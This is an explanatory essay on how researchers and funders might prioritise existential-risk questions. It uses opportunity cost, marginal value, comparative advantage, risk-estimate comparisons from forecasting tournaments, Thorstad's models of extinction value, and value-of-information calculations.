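# Opportunity cost in choosing which existential risk questions to investigate first

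## Questions, researchers and what each choice gives up

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Few people do it, and a researcher who spends a year on nuclear war can't spend that year on pandemics or the ethics of future generations. Choosing well among such questions takes some economics, some decision analysis and a fair amount of philosophy, because researchers disagree about what they are trying to protect and what threatens it.

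### The risks and the people who study them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The latter includes outcomes in which people survive but never recover, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Global catastrophic risks are risks of serious harm to civilisation on a global scale, whether or not the harm is permanent, so they include all existential risks and many others.

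How much harm counts as "serious" is a matter of convention. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect several thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. The book that introduced the term "global catastrophic risk" used 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses. In 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation used the death of a tenth of the world's population, and in 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues raised this to a quarter. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population, which meets the first threshold but not the two later ones.

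By the 1950s, scientists were warning that nuclear weapons might end the human species, but Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the unified field to a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated all existential risks as one subject. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it has since closed), and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in 2011. Economists, climate modellers, biologists and policy researchers joined the philosophers in the field.

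The field is still small. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open catalogue of scholarly work for the field's two main terms. They found about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, with authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributing around 60% of the publications. The count includes some documents that mention the terms only in passing, and it misses much of the field's output, which, as Sundaram and Mani point out, circulates in informal reports, shared online documents and forum posts.

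### What two years cost

The opportunity cost of an action is the value of the best alternative given up for it. Econlib's *Opportunity Cost* uses the usual example of a trip to the cinema, for which you give up the price of the ticket and the pleasure of the book you would otherwise have read at home. Buchanan (2008) argues in *Opportunity Cost* that if nothing people value were scarce, nobody would have to choose, and so nobody would have to give anything up. In existential risk research, the scarce resource is often skilled researchers' time.

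Suppose a researcher has two years of funding, enough for one of three projects. She can study the ethics of future generations, the chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation, or safeguards against engineered pandemics. Using invented numbers and units, say her work would do 10 units of good on the ethics, 8 on nuclear war and 7 on pandemics. If she chooses the ethics, her opportunity cost is 8, the value of the best project she gives up. The values of the other two projects aren't added together because she could have done only one of them. She therefore does 2 units more good than she would have done with her next best option. If she chose pandemics instead, she would do 7 units of good at an opportunity cost of 10.

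It is also easy to count the same sacrifice twice. In Econlib's example, someone adds the budget cost of a war to the value of the health care that the same money could have bought, even though the money matters only because of what else it could buy. A funder makes the same error by counting both a researcher's salary and the project it would otherwise have funded as costs.

The figures 10, 8 and 7 are marginal values. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work, given the work other people are already doing. It can be low even for an enormously important question, usually because of diminishing returns. Each additional unit of work tends to add less than the one before, because the first people to work on a question take the easiest and most useful parts. Suppose three capable philosophers take up the ethics of future generations a month before our researcher starts, and the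 value of her contribution there drops from 10 to 6. The subject is as important as before, but her best choice is now the nuclear question, at 8, and its opportunity cost is 7, the value of the pandemic project.

Returns do not always diminish from the start. In an essay on why the research organisation Convergence was founded, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson expect progress in a young field to be slow at first, because concepts have to be clarified before anyone can use them. On that view, the fifth person to work on a question may achieve more than the first.

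Estimating marginal value also means finding out how much relevant work already exists, which is difficult. Jehn and colleagues searched for documents that use the words "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and sorted them into ten clusters according to the sources they cite in common. Artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics each have a cluster. Nuclear war has none, although scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change. The search terms may explain the absence, since a historian of deterrence may well write many relevant books without using either phrase. Such work still lowers the marginal value of the next study.

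The same data appear to show an opportunity cost across the whole field. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed level. The total dipped, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that researchers had put other subjects aside to work on COVID-19, inside or outside academia. Document counts cannot show which researchers switched, or whether switching was worthwhile, since that depends on the value of the papers they would otherwise have written.

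### Framework questions and threat questions

The three projects differ in how many risks they cover. The ethics of future generations is a framework question, meaning one about values, definitions, methods or overall strategy whose answer bears on many risks at once. The nuclear and pandemic projects address threat questions, which are about how likely one danger is, how it would unfold, or what would reduce it.

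Researchers are working on quite different framework questions, including what "existential catastrophe" should mean. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds that it fails. Humanity will eventually die out, if only through the heat death of the universe. Extinction is bad when it comes early, and an extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe that bears on any decision.

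Another question is whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence. Beard and Torres describe the "totalist" form of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that adds to the total well-being in the universe. On this view, extinction is an immense loss because it prevents all future good lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that utilitarians should want to make people happy and be neutral about making happy people. If Narveson is right, those missing lives don't count against extinction, which makes it much closer in badness to a disaster that kills most but not all people. Either answer would change the case for working on nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids all at once.

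Giving What We Can's *Global priorities research* raises the more practical framework question of whether philanthropists should spend their money now or invest it and spend it later.

Threat questions are narrower and usually easier to picture. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and other scientists asked whether soot from cities burned in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to destroy the world's harvests, and perhaps humanity with them. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that modern climate models make a winter severe enough to kill everyone look very unlikely, though uncertainty about the models limits confidence in this. It also raises the question of whether a couple of trained biologists could build a virus as contagious as the 1918 influenza, deadlier, and able to spread unnoticed for years. For volcanoes,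 Sundaram and Mani cite a 2021 study of whether a large eruption, well short of a supervolcano, could do global damage if it happened beside a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables.

The distinction between framework and threat questions is different from the distinction between philosophical and scientific ones. Giving What We Can separates questions about how things should be from questions about how things are, and a framework question can be of either kind. Whether economic growth reduces existential risk is a question about how things are, mostly for economists, and its answer would bear on nearly every danger. So would knowing how likely civilisation is to recover after a collapse, one of the open questions that Rozendal and colleagues list. Nuclear war, an engineered plague and a huge eruption all become more or less alarming depending on what the survivors could rebuild.

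Rozendal and colleagues also divide research into three levels: what to value, how best to reach a high-level goal, and how to carry out a particular plan. They argue that the further a question is from action, the more widely its answer applies, but the less specific its recommendations are. A theory of what we owe to future people bears on many decisions but gives a public health agency almost no help in choosing which masks to stockpile.

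Some questions are partly about method and partly about a particular danger. One is how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. A procedure that works for one unprecedented disaster may work for others, but each danger also has its own physics or biology. According to the review by Jehn and colleagues, two separate studies found that researchers use many different approaches to such estimates, some clearly better than others, and that the field often relies on flawed ones.

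Baum (2022) finds flaws in the common argument that natural hazards are unlikely to kill off humanity now because they have failed to do so throughout its long history. Baum concludes that the risk of global catastrophe from natural sources may be significantly larger than earlier analyses had found. The dispute is partly about what a record of survival can prove, which affects every natural risk, and partly about facts specific to each hazard. For example, a solar storm that hunter-gatherers would have seen only as an aurora can damage the electricity grids on which modern cities depend.

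A question can also be conceptual but confined to one danger. In the climate cluster, Jehn and colleagues found only two documents that asked what an existential risk from climate change would be. One defined it in terms of threats to survival and basic needs, for anyone from a single person to humanity at large. The other used temperature, classing warming above 5 °C as worse than catastrophic. These definitions cover very different sets of futures, so a climate modeller who wants to estimate "the existential risk" has to choose one before running a model.

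### Who chooses, and why their costs differ

Individual researchers choose what to work on, within limits set by employers and grants, and no central body allocates the field's questions. Institutes choose themes and hire for them. An early agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, listed only broad themes and left the fruitful questions within each theme to be identified later. By November 2024 the institute had separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosophy agenda covered the ethics of the long-term future, minds and well-being, the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and broad questions about how to prioritise. Funders choose among institutes and people, and often among causes unrelated to existential risk.

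A funder who pays for a study of pandemic safeguards gives up the best other grant it could have made. An institute gives up the best other use of its existing staff. What an individual gives up depends on what she is good at, so comparative advantage is the useful idea here.

In two years, a moral philosopher might be able to write four useful papers on the ethics of future generations or one on pandemic safeguards. In the same time, a virologist might be able to write five on the ethics or ten on the safeguards. For each ethics paper, the virologist would give up two papers on safeguards, while the philosopher would give up a quarter of one. The philosopher therefore has the lower opportunity cost in ethics, which is called a comparative advantage, even though the virologist is better at both kinds of work. If each works where they have the comparative advantage, together they produce four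 ethics papers and ten on safeguards. If they swap, they produce five ethics papers and one on safeguards.

This determines who should do which kind of work, but not how much of each kind is worth having. If a paper on safeguards did more than four times as much good as a paper on ethics, even the philosopher should switch to safeguards, and if it did less than half as much, the virologist should take up ethics. Anywhere in the wide range between those ratios, both should stay where they are, so two people can agree completely about the importance of every question and still be right to work on different ones. Rozendal and colleagues similarly conclude that moral philosophers who already accept the case for reducing existential risk may do best to stay in moral philosophy, even though the new considerations they find will probably be minor.

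Training widens the differences in what a researcher gives up by choosing one field over another. A student who has not yet specialised gives up about as much whichever field she chooses, so the importance of the questions should count for more in her decision. A funder has even more freedom because it can quickly move money from virology to philosophy, but it can hire only people already trained in those fields.

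### The largest risk and the first question

Most published advice on priorities ranks dangers or problems. 80,000 Hours compares global problems by their scale, how many people already work on them, and how easy it is to make progress. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), an article on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's website about where the field should go next, begins with how scholars can choose which risks to prioritise. But knowing which risk is largest is not enough to decide which question somebody should study first.

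Asteroids are near the bottom of the list of threats in the 80,000 Hours overview, but astronomers can track them and work out whether a large one is on course to hit the Earth, possibly early enough for someone to act. So a question about a small risk can be more worth investigating than those about a large risk, if nobody yet knows how to answer the latter or their answers wouldn't change any decision. Narveson's question about making happy people appears on no list of risks because it isn't about a danger, but its answer could change how much nearly every threat on the 80,000 Hours list matters.

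Suppose our researcher becomes convinced that engineered pandemics are the worst of the dangers she is considering. How she should spend her two years still depends on what she could find out in that time, whether anyone would act differently on hearing it, and whether someone better placed would soon find it out without her.

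## Ranking the risks themselves

A researcher who calls engineered pandemics the worst danger has compared them with the others, even if only implicitly. The usual way to make the comparison explicit is to multiply three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve, and neglectedness is how little work the problem gets now. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* applies them to whole fields, such as pandemic prevention and global health, and to projects within a field, such as malaria research and HIV research.

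### Three ratios and a shortcut

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns each factor into a ratio:

Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in workers

Neglectedness = percentage increase in workers ÷ number of extra workers

When you multiply the three factors, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra worker, which is marginal value. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 10,000 units of good, and 100 people work on it. One more person is a 1% increase. If 1% more work solves 0.1% of the problem, the extra person does 10 units of good. The product equals marginal value by definition, so errors can come only from the numbers people put in. People split marginal value into three factors because the parts may be easier to estimate than the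 whole.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to assess. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, then began asking what share of a problem people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow.

To get from a doubling to a single extra worker, you need an assumption about how fast returns diminish. A common one is that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling solves the same share of the problem. Going from 50 workers to 100 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If R people work on a problem, the share they solve is k ln R plus a constant, where k stands for tractability, and one more worker adds about k/R. (If a doubling solves 10% of the problem, k is about 0.14.) Write r for the probability of extinction from some danger and V for the value that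 extinction would destroy, so that the importance of the problem is rV. Then

marginal value = V × r × k ÷ R.

If V and k are the same for every danger, they don't affect the ranking, which then depends only on r/R, the size of the risk divided by the work already done on it.

### Estimates of the risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. He rated artificial intelligence as the largest individual risk, at 10%. These estimates are one scholar's judgements, though many people have since used them.

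The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised their numbers. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for years after 2030, which were too distant to check. Participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored better the closer they came.

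The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts beside Ord's estimates.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
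| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 16.67% | 1% | 6% |

The figures in the expert column come from different groups. The AI figure is the median of 29 AI experts, the nuclear figure is the median of 13 nuclear experts, and the total of 6%, which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports, is the median across experts in several fields. The superforecasters' figures for pathogens come from a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a public debate would spread dangerous information. Ord's figures cover a longer period and more outcomes, including a ruined future in which people survive, so the gap between his column and the others overstates how much he and the forecasters disagree.

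The ranking also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. But for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, they ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%, compared with 2.13% for AI. Many participants argued that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive on remote islands and in the Arctic. Anyone who agrees with Narveson that the future lives extinction would prevent don't count against it therefore has some reason to rank risks by the catastrophe figures. On the superforecasters' numbers, that would put nuclear war first.

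### A ranking with staffing included

Suppose 1,000 people work on extinction risk from AI and 50 on extinction risk from nuclear war (both numbers are invented). With the superforecasters' figures, r/R is 0.00038 percentage points per worker for AI (0.38 ÷ 1,000) and about 0.0015 for nuclear war (0.074 ÷ 50). With the experts' figures, it is 0.003 for AI and 0.011 for nuclear war. In both cases r/R is nearly four times as high for nuclear war, so nuclear war ranks first.

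The two groups disagree greatly about how dangerous the world is, but the order of the risks per worker is the same on either group's figures. Both rate the AI risk at a little over five times the nuclear risk, but AI has twenty times as many workers, so nuclear war ranks above it. AI would come first only if it had less than about five times as many workers as nuclear war.

Ord's figures reverse the order, giving 0.01 for AI and 0.002 for nuclear war, because he rates the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. The order also reverses if you compare the AI experts' 3% with the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Mixing the two groups' estimates is an easy mistake when copying numbers from a summary. Someone could mix them deliberately, but would need a reason to trust the specialists on AI and not on nuclear war.

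The count of 50 nuclear workers is also uncertain, because it is unclear whether to include people such as historians of deterrence, who may make a war less likely even if they do nothing about nuclear winter. If the true number is above about 190, AI ranks first for both groups of forecasters.

So far the example has assumed that the two risks are equally tractable. If doubling the work on AI would remove four times as large a share of the risk as doubling the work on nuclear war, AI would rank higher on both sets of figures. 80,000 Hours gives a range for tractability of 1% to 100%, so a fourfold difference between two problems would be unremarkable. Nobody has measured the tractability of either risk.

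The tournament's participants informally made a version of this calculation. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how they would divide 100 new researchers, or an extra $10,000, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on catastrophes. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they believed it should get less in total than nuclear risk. Participants might have answered differently if they had been told that AI had twenty times the staff.

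*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, with little justification. Very small fields show why someone might think so. If only one person in the world worked on non-anthropogenic extinction risks, r/R would be 0.0043, higher than for AI or nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures, almost entirely because r is divided by one. The logarithmic rule implies that the first few people in a field achieve far more than anyone after them, whereas Rozendal and colleagues expect early work to go slowly. The rule is safer for comparing two established fields than for comparing a large field with an almost empty one. For an almost empty field, it is better to ask directly what the next person could do.

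### How much weight the estimates can bear

Nobody has observed a species like ours go extinct from any of these causes, so forecasters have no frequency to start from. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants disagreed even about how often nuclear catastrophes have happened. Most said never, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave them one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some participants tried counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each had come to catastrophe, and some near misses may still be secret.

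They also disagreed about nuclear winter, which matters more for extinction than for smaller disasters. Some believed a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. The institute lists published estimates of the nuclear threat over roughly the next century, ranging from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. The AI estimates Hadshar collects vary even more, from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%. Differences in definitions and dates explain some of the spread, but not most of it.

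Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, with rewards for good arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

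Reciprocal scoring offers a possible way to tell whose forecasts to trust, and those who scored well tended to give lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that expert group had only five people. The superforecasters also owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run events are hard to find.

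The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The data therefore don't support treating the experts as better guides to extinction, even though their Olympiad forecast was closer.

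Faster AI progress could still change the superforecasters' estimates, by their own reasoning. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI systems could cheaply replace human labour. On this assumption, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to about 6% among the experts who answered. With these higher figures, the staffing example gives AI 0.001 against 0.0015 for nuclear war on the superforecasters' numbers, and 0.006 against 0.011 on the experts'. Nuclear war stays ahead, though not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that forecasts catastrophes under specified scenarios for AI progress. This design can separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how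 dangerous it would be.

The usual defence of ranking on such poor evidence is that a researcher has to choose something, and if she doesn't write down numbers she will use vaguer ones without noticing. A better defence is that a ranking needs only ratios. If one person's estimate for every danger is ten times another's, they will still rank the dangers in the same order. Roughly this happened in the tournament, where superforecasters put the risk from AI at 5.1 times the risk from nuclear war and experts put it at 5.5 times.

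But ratios aren't always so stable. Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the relative sizes of AI, nuclear and natural risks, yet in the figures she lists, Ord's ratio of AI to nuclear risk is about twenty times theirs. They disagree even more about engineered pathogens, which Ord rates 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters rate about a seventh as dangerous. A researcher choosing between pandemics and nuclear war would therefore rank them in opposite orders depending on which of the two best-known sets of estimates she used, even before considering how many people already work on each.

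Comparisons are more reliable when the risks differ greatly in size. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is one in 100,000 per year and the next largest is one in ten billion. Cutting the largest by 10% would then improve humanity's chance of survival more than halving all the others together. No plausible error in estimating staffing or tractability would reverse that ranking. But most of the choices people find difficult are between risks within about a factor of ten of each other.

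### Why a dangerous world can lower the value of reducing one danger

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, on most assumptions, a high chance of extinction does not make preventing extinction more valuable, even though it seems obvious that it would.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same chance r of ending in extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r and survives through the next with probability (1 − r)², so the expected value of the future, summed over all centuries, is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

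If someone cuts this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f without affecting later centuries, the chance of extinction this century falls by fr. Survival secures this century and everything expected after it, which is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents extinction more often, but the future it saves will probably be shorter.

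It gets worse if you hold the size of the reduction fixed. Suppose our researcher's work on pandemics takes one percentage point off the total risk this century. She gains half a century of value if the total from all causes was 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it was 20%, because people who survive a pandemic still face all the other risks. So the higher she thinks the risk from AI is, the less she should value her work on pandemics.

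Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to the usual view. If each century is better than the last, saving the future is worth more, but high risk does even more to weaken the case for saving it. When value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. If value is constant and the risk is 20%, an action that could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

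In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published calculations. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. But this value depends on reducing the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must stay below about two in a million for ten million centuries, which nobody alive today can arrange.

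Thorstad also criticizes a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%, with a million years of human life at stake. On their highest figure for the risk, 2% per century, this costs about 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces the risk in this century only, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. On their lowest figure for biological risk, the cost is about $3 million.

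These corrections matter much more for choosing between existential risk and malaria than for ranking existential risks against each other. Removing a percentage point of risk this century is worth 0.01 × v/r whether the risk comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war, so a high total risk shrinks the value of each reduction in the same proportion. The order changes only if the reductions last for different lengths of time, or if the futures they save differ in value. Effective Thesis' *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction* lists a case of unequal futures, suggested by the Forethought Foundation, among its open research questions. A civilisation saved from an asteroid is an average one, but a civilisation saved from nuclear war was inclined to fight one, so its future may be worth less, which would mean a smaller V for nuclear risk in the formula.

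People who hold that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable usually reply that the danger is temporary. On this "time of perils" view, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, provided that the perilous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth three. He compares the short and long periods to facing a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend and for a year. In the first case you should do everything you can to survive, but in the second you'd do better to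 enjoy the time you have.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. The best argument he finds to the contrary comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model has people spend more on safety as they grow richer, so that risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction expect it to come from new technology, and that the model assumes societies spend wisely. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could itself end the perilous period by putting someone, or something, in a position to manage all the other risks. This omission is important for ranking risks. If the suggestion is right, work that makes AI go well would also reduce every later danger, and the 0.38% or 3% in the table would understate its importance.

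### When the risks have to be ranked together

Even with perfect estimates of each danger, a government may not be able to decide what to do from a ranked list. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes should sometimes not avert one of them, even though the benefit of averting it, considered separately, exceeds the cost.

This is partly because projects on this scale change how rich everyone is. Suppose that removing any one of three threats would raise welfare by 5 units and cost 30% of national income. Giving up the first 30% lowers welfare by 4 units, because people cut back on luxuries. Giving up another 30% lowers it by 11, because they go without heating and decent food. Each project would do more good than harm on its own, but the country should carry out only one.

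Attitudes to risk also matter. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains that a society which has just removed the threat of catastrophic climate change will pay less for a defence against asteroids, even though the asteroids are as dangerous as before. In Martin and Pindyck's numerical example, society would be willing to pay to avert any one of seven possible catastrophes by itself, but the best policy is to avert only five. One of the two left alone is the most damaging, a climate catastrophe that permanently removes 20% of world output, because they assume it is relatively unlikely. The inputs are rough guesses, and a more risk-averse society would be keener to avert the climate catastrophe. But no simple rule, such as dealing with the worst catastrophe first, gives the right answer in general. Finding the best policy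 requires comparing whole sets of catastrophes to avert, and with seven catastrophes there are 128 possible sets.

In this example, removing one threat makes it less valuable to remove the next. In Thorstad's model, it makes it more valuable. Suppose danger A carries a 10% risk of extinction per century, danger B 9%, and everything else 1%. Permanently eliminating B while A remains extends the expected future from about 4 centuries to about 8. If A is already gone, eliminating B extends it from 9 centuries to 99, a gain more than twenty times as large. The two models differ because the climate catastrophe leaves people poorer but alive, so they can grow more relaxed about the remaining threats, whereas extinction from A would cancel the gains from eliminating B.

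Risks can also share causes. Effective Thesis notes that averting an extinction risk is worth less if it is correlated with others. If the political breakdown that leads to nuclear war also tends to lead to biological attacks, many of the worlds saved from nuclear war will still be destroyed by biological attacks. A table with one row for each risk can't show this correlation, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports that most economic models still treat hazards as independent.

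This difficulty is smaller for a single researcher. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for marginal projects, meaning those too small to affect the whole economy, and two years of one person's time easily qualifies. She can take what everyone else is doing as given and ask where her own work would add most. Her answer will hold only while other people's spending and the other risks stay roughly the same. If governments began spending a twentieth of world output on preventing pandemics, or if AI turned out to be much safer than people feared, the value of work on nuclear war would change even if nothing about nuclear weapons had.

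## Calculating what an answer is worth to a decision

In the staffing example, nuclear war ranked above AI whether the superforecasters or the experts were right, but a proper count of the people working on nuclear war could have reversed the order. For a researcher choosing between those two dangers, that count was therefore worth more than knowing which group was right, even though that is one of the field's most disputed questions.

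The standard measure in decision analysis is the value of information, which is how much better you can expect a decision to turn out if you answer a question before making it. An answer that would leave the decision unchanged has no value in this sense.

### Learning first and choosing second

The easiest case to calculate is perfect information, which means learning the answer for certain. Its expected value, usually shortened to EVPI, is

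EVPI = E[max value] − max E[value],

where E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The first term is what you can expect if you learn the answer and then pick the best option. The second is what you can expect if you have to pick now.

Suppose a funder is choosing between project X, which would make extinction less likely, and project Y, which would help people alive today. X is worth 10 units if moral view F1 is right and 2 if F2 is right. (F1 could be the totalist view that missing future lives are an immense loss, and F2 Narveson's view that they aren't.) Y is worth 6 either way, and the funder gives each view a probability of one half.

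| | If F1 is right | If F2 is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund X | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Fund Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learn the answer, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

She can expect 6 from either project if she chooses now and 8 if she learns the answer first, so the answer is worth 2. If Y were worth 12 either way, she would fund Y whatever she learned, and the answer would be worth nothing to this decision.

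*A general treatment of the moral value of information*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a choice between two drugs to show a quicker way to get the same result. You multiply the gain from changing your mind by the chance that you will change it. If the funder was leaning towards X, she has a one in two chance of learning that she should switch to Y, which would gain her 4 units, so the answer is worth 2 units to her.

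The answer is worth most when the options have similar expected values. It would be worth 1.5 if Y were worth 7, but only 0.5 if Y were worth 9. The answer is also worth less to a funder who is already confident. If she is 90% sure of F1, she will pick X and has a one in ten chance of learning that she was wrong, so the answer is worth 0.4 to her.

The value of an answer rises in proportion to the stakes. If you multiply every figure in the table by a thousand, the answer is worth 2,000. This is a large part of why research on extinction looks so valuable. Karger and colleagues claim that even modest gains in information, useful for planning only one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. That holds only if the information would change somebody's decision. When Y is worth 12, the answer is worth nothing, even if the stakes are a thousand times higher.

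Research seldom gives certainty, so EVPI is an upper limit on what a study is worth. Suppose a study of the moral question identifies the right view 80% of the time. If it points to F1, the funder should be 80% confident in F1, which makes X worth 8.4. If it points to F2, she should fund Y and get 6. The average is 7.2, so the study is worth 1.2, compared with 2 for certainty. Weak evidence can be worth nothing. If Y is worth 7 and the study is right only 60% of the time, even a result in favour of F1 raises X only to 6.8, so she will fund Y whatever the study finds.

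### Paying for moral answers

Decision analysts developed these calculations for facts about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug works. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that the same method applies to moral questions, and try it on a foundation with $10 million to give away. The foundation can buy malaria nets, where $100 provides a year of healthy human life, or support campaigns to get hens out of cages, where $100 spares each of 3,800 hens a year in a cage. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that sparing one hen that year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

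On her current beliefs, the nets are worth 100,000 healthy years and the hens 38,000, so she should buy nets. But if the 1% view is right, the hens are worth 3.8 million, and she would gain 3.7 million by switching. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for a certain answer. If the money had to come out of her $10 million budget, she should pay up to $2.7 million, or 27% of it.

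MacAskill and his co-authors observe that foundations almost never spend money this way. They usually pick a cause and then look for the best projects within it, even though choosing the cause was also a moral judgement. But the 27% depends heavily on invented confidence levels. If the leader gave the second view a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the answer would be worth about $370,000.

The same authors also measure an answer's value in years of work. In their example, Sophie is choosing between two careers. As an aid worker she would save a hundred lives in poor countries, and as a lawyer she would greatly improve the lives of 22 relatives. She is 95% confident that helping her family matters a hundred times as much as helping strangers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the two matter equally. On these beliefs she should become a lawyer. But so much is at stake if she is wrong that she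 should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics, if this would tell her for certain which view is right.

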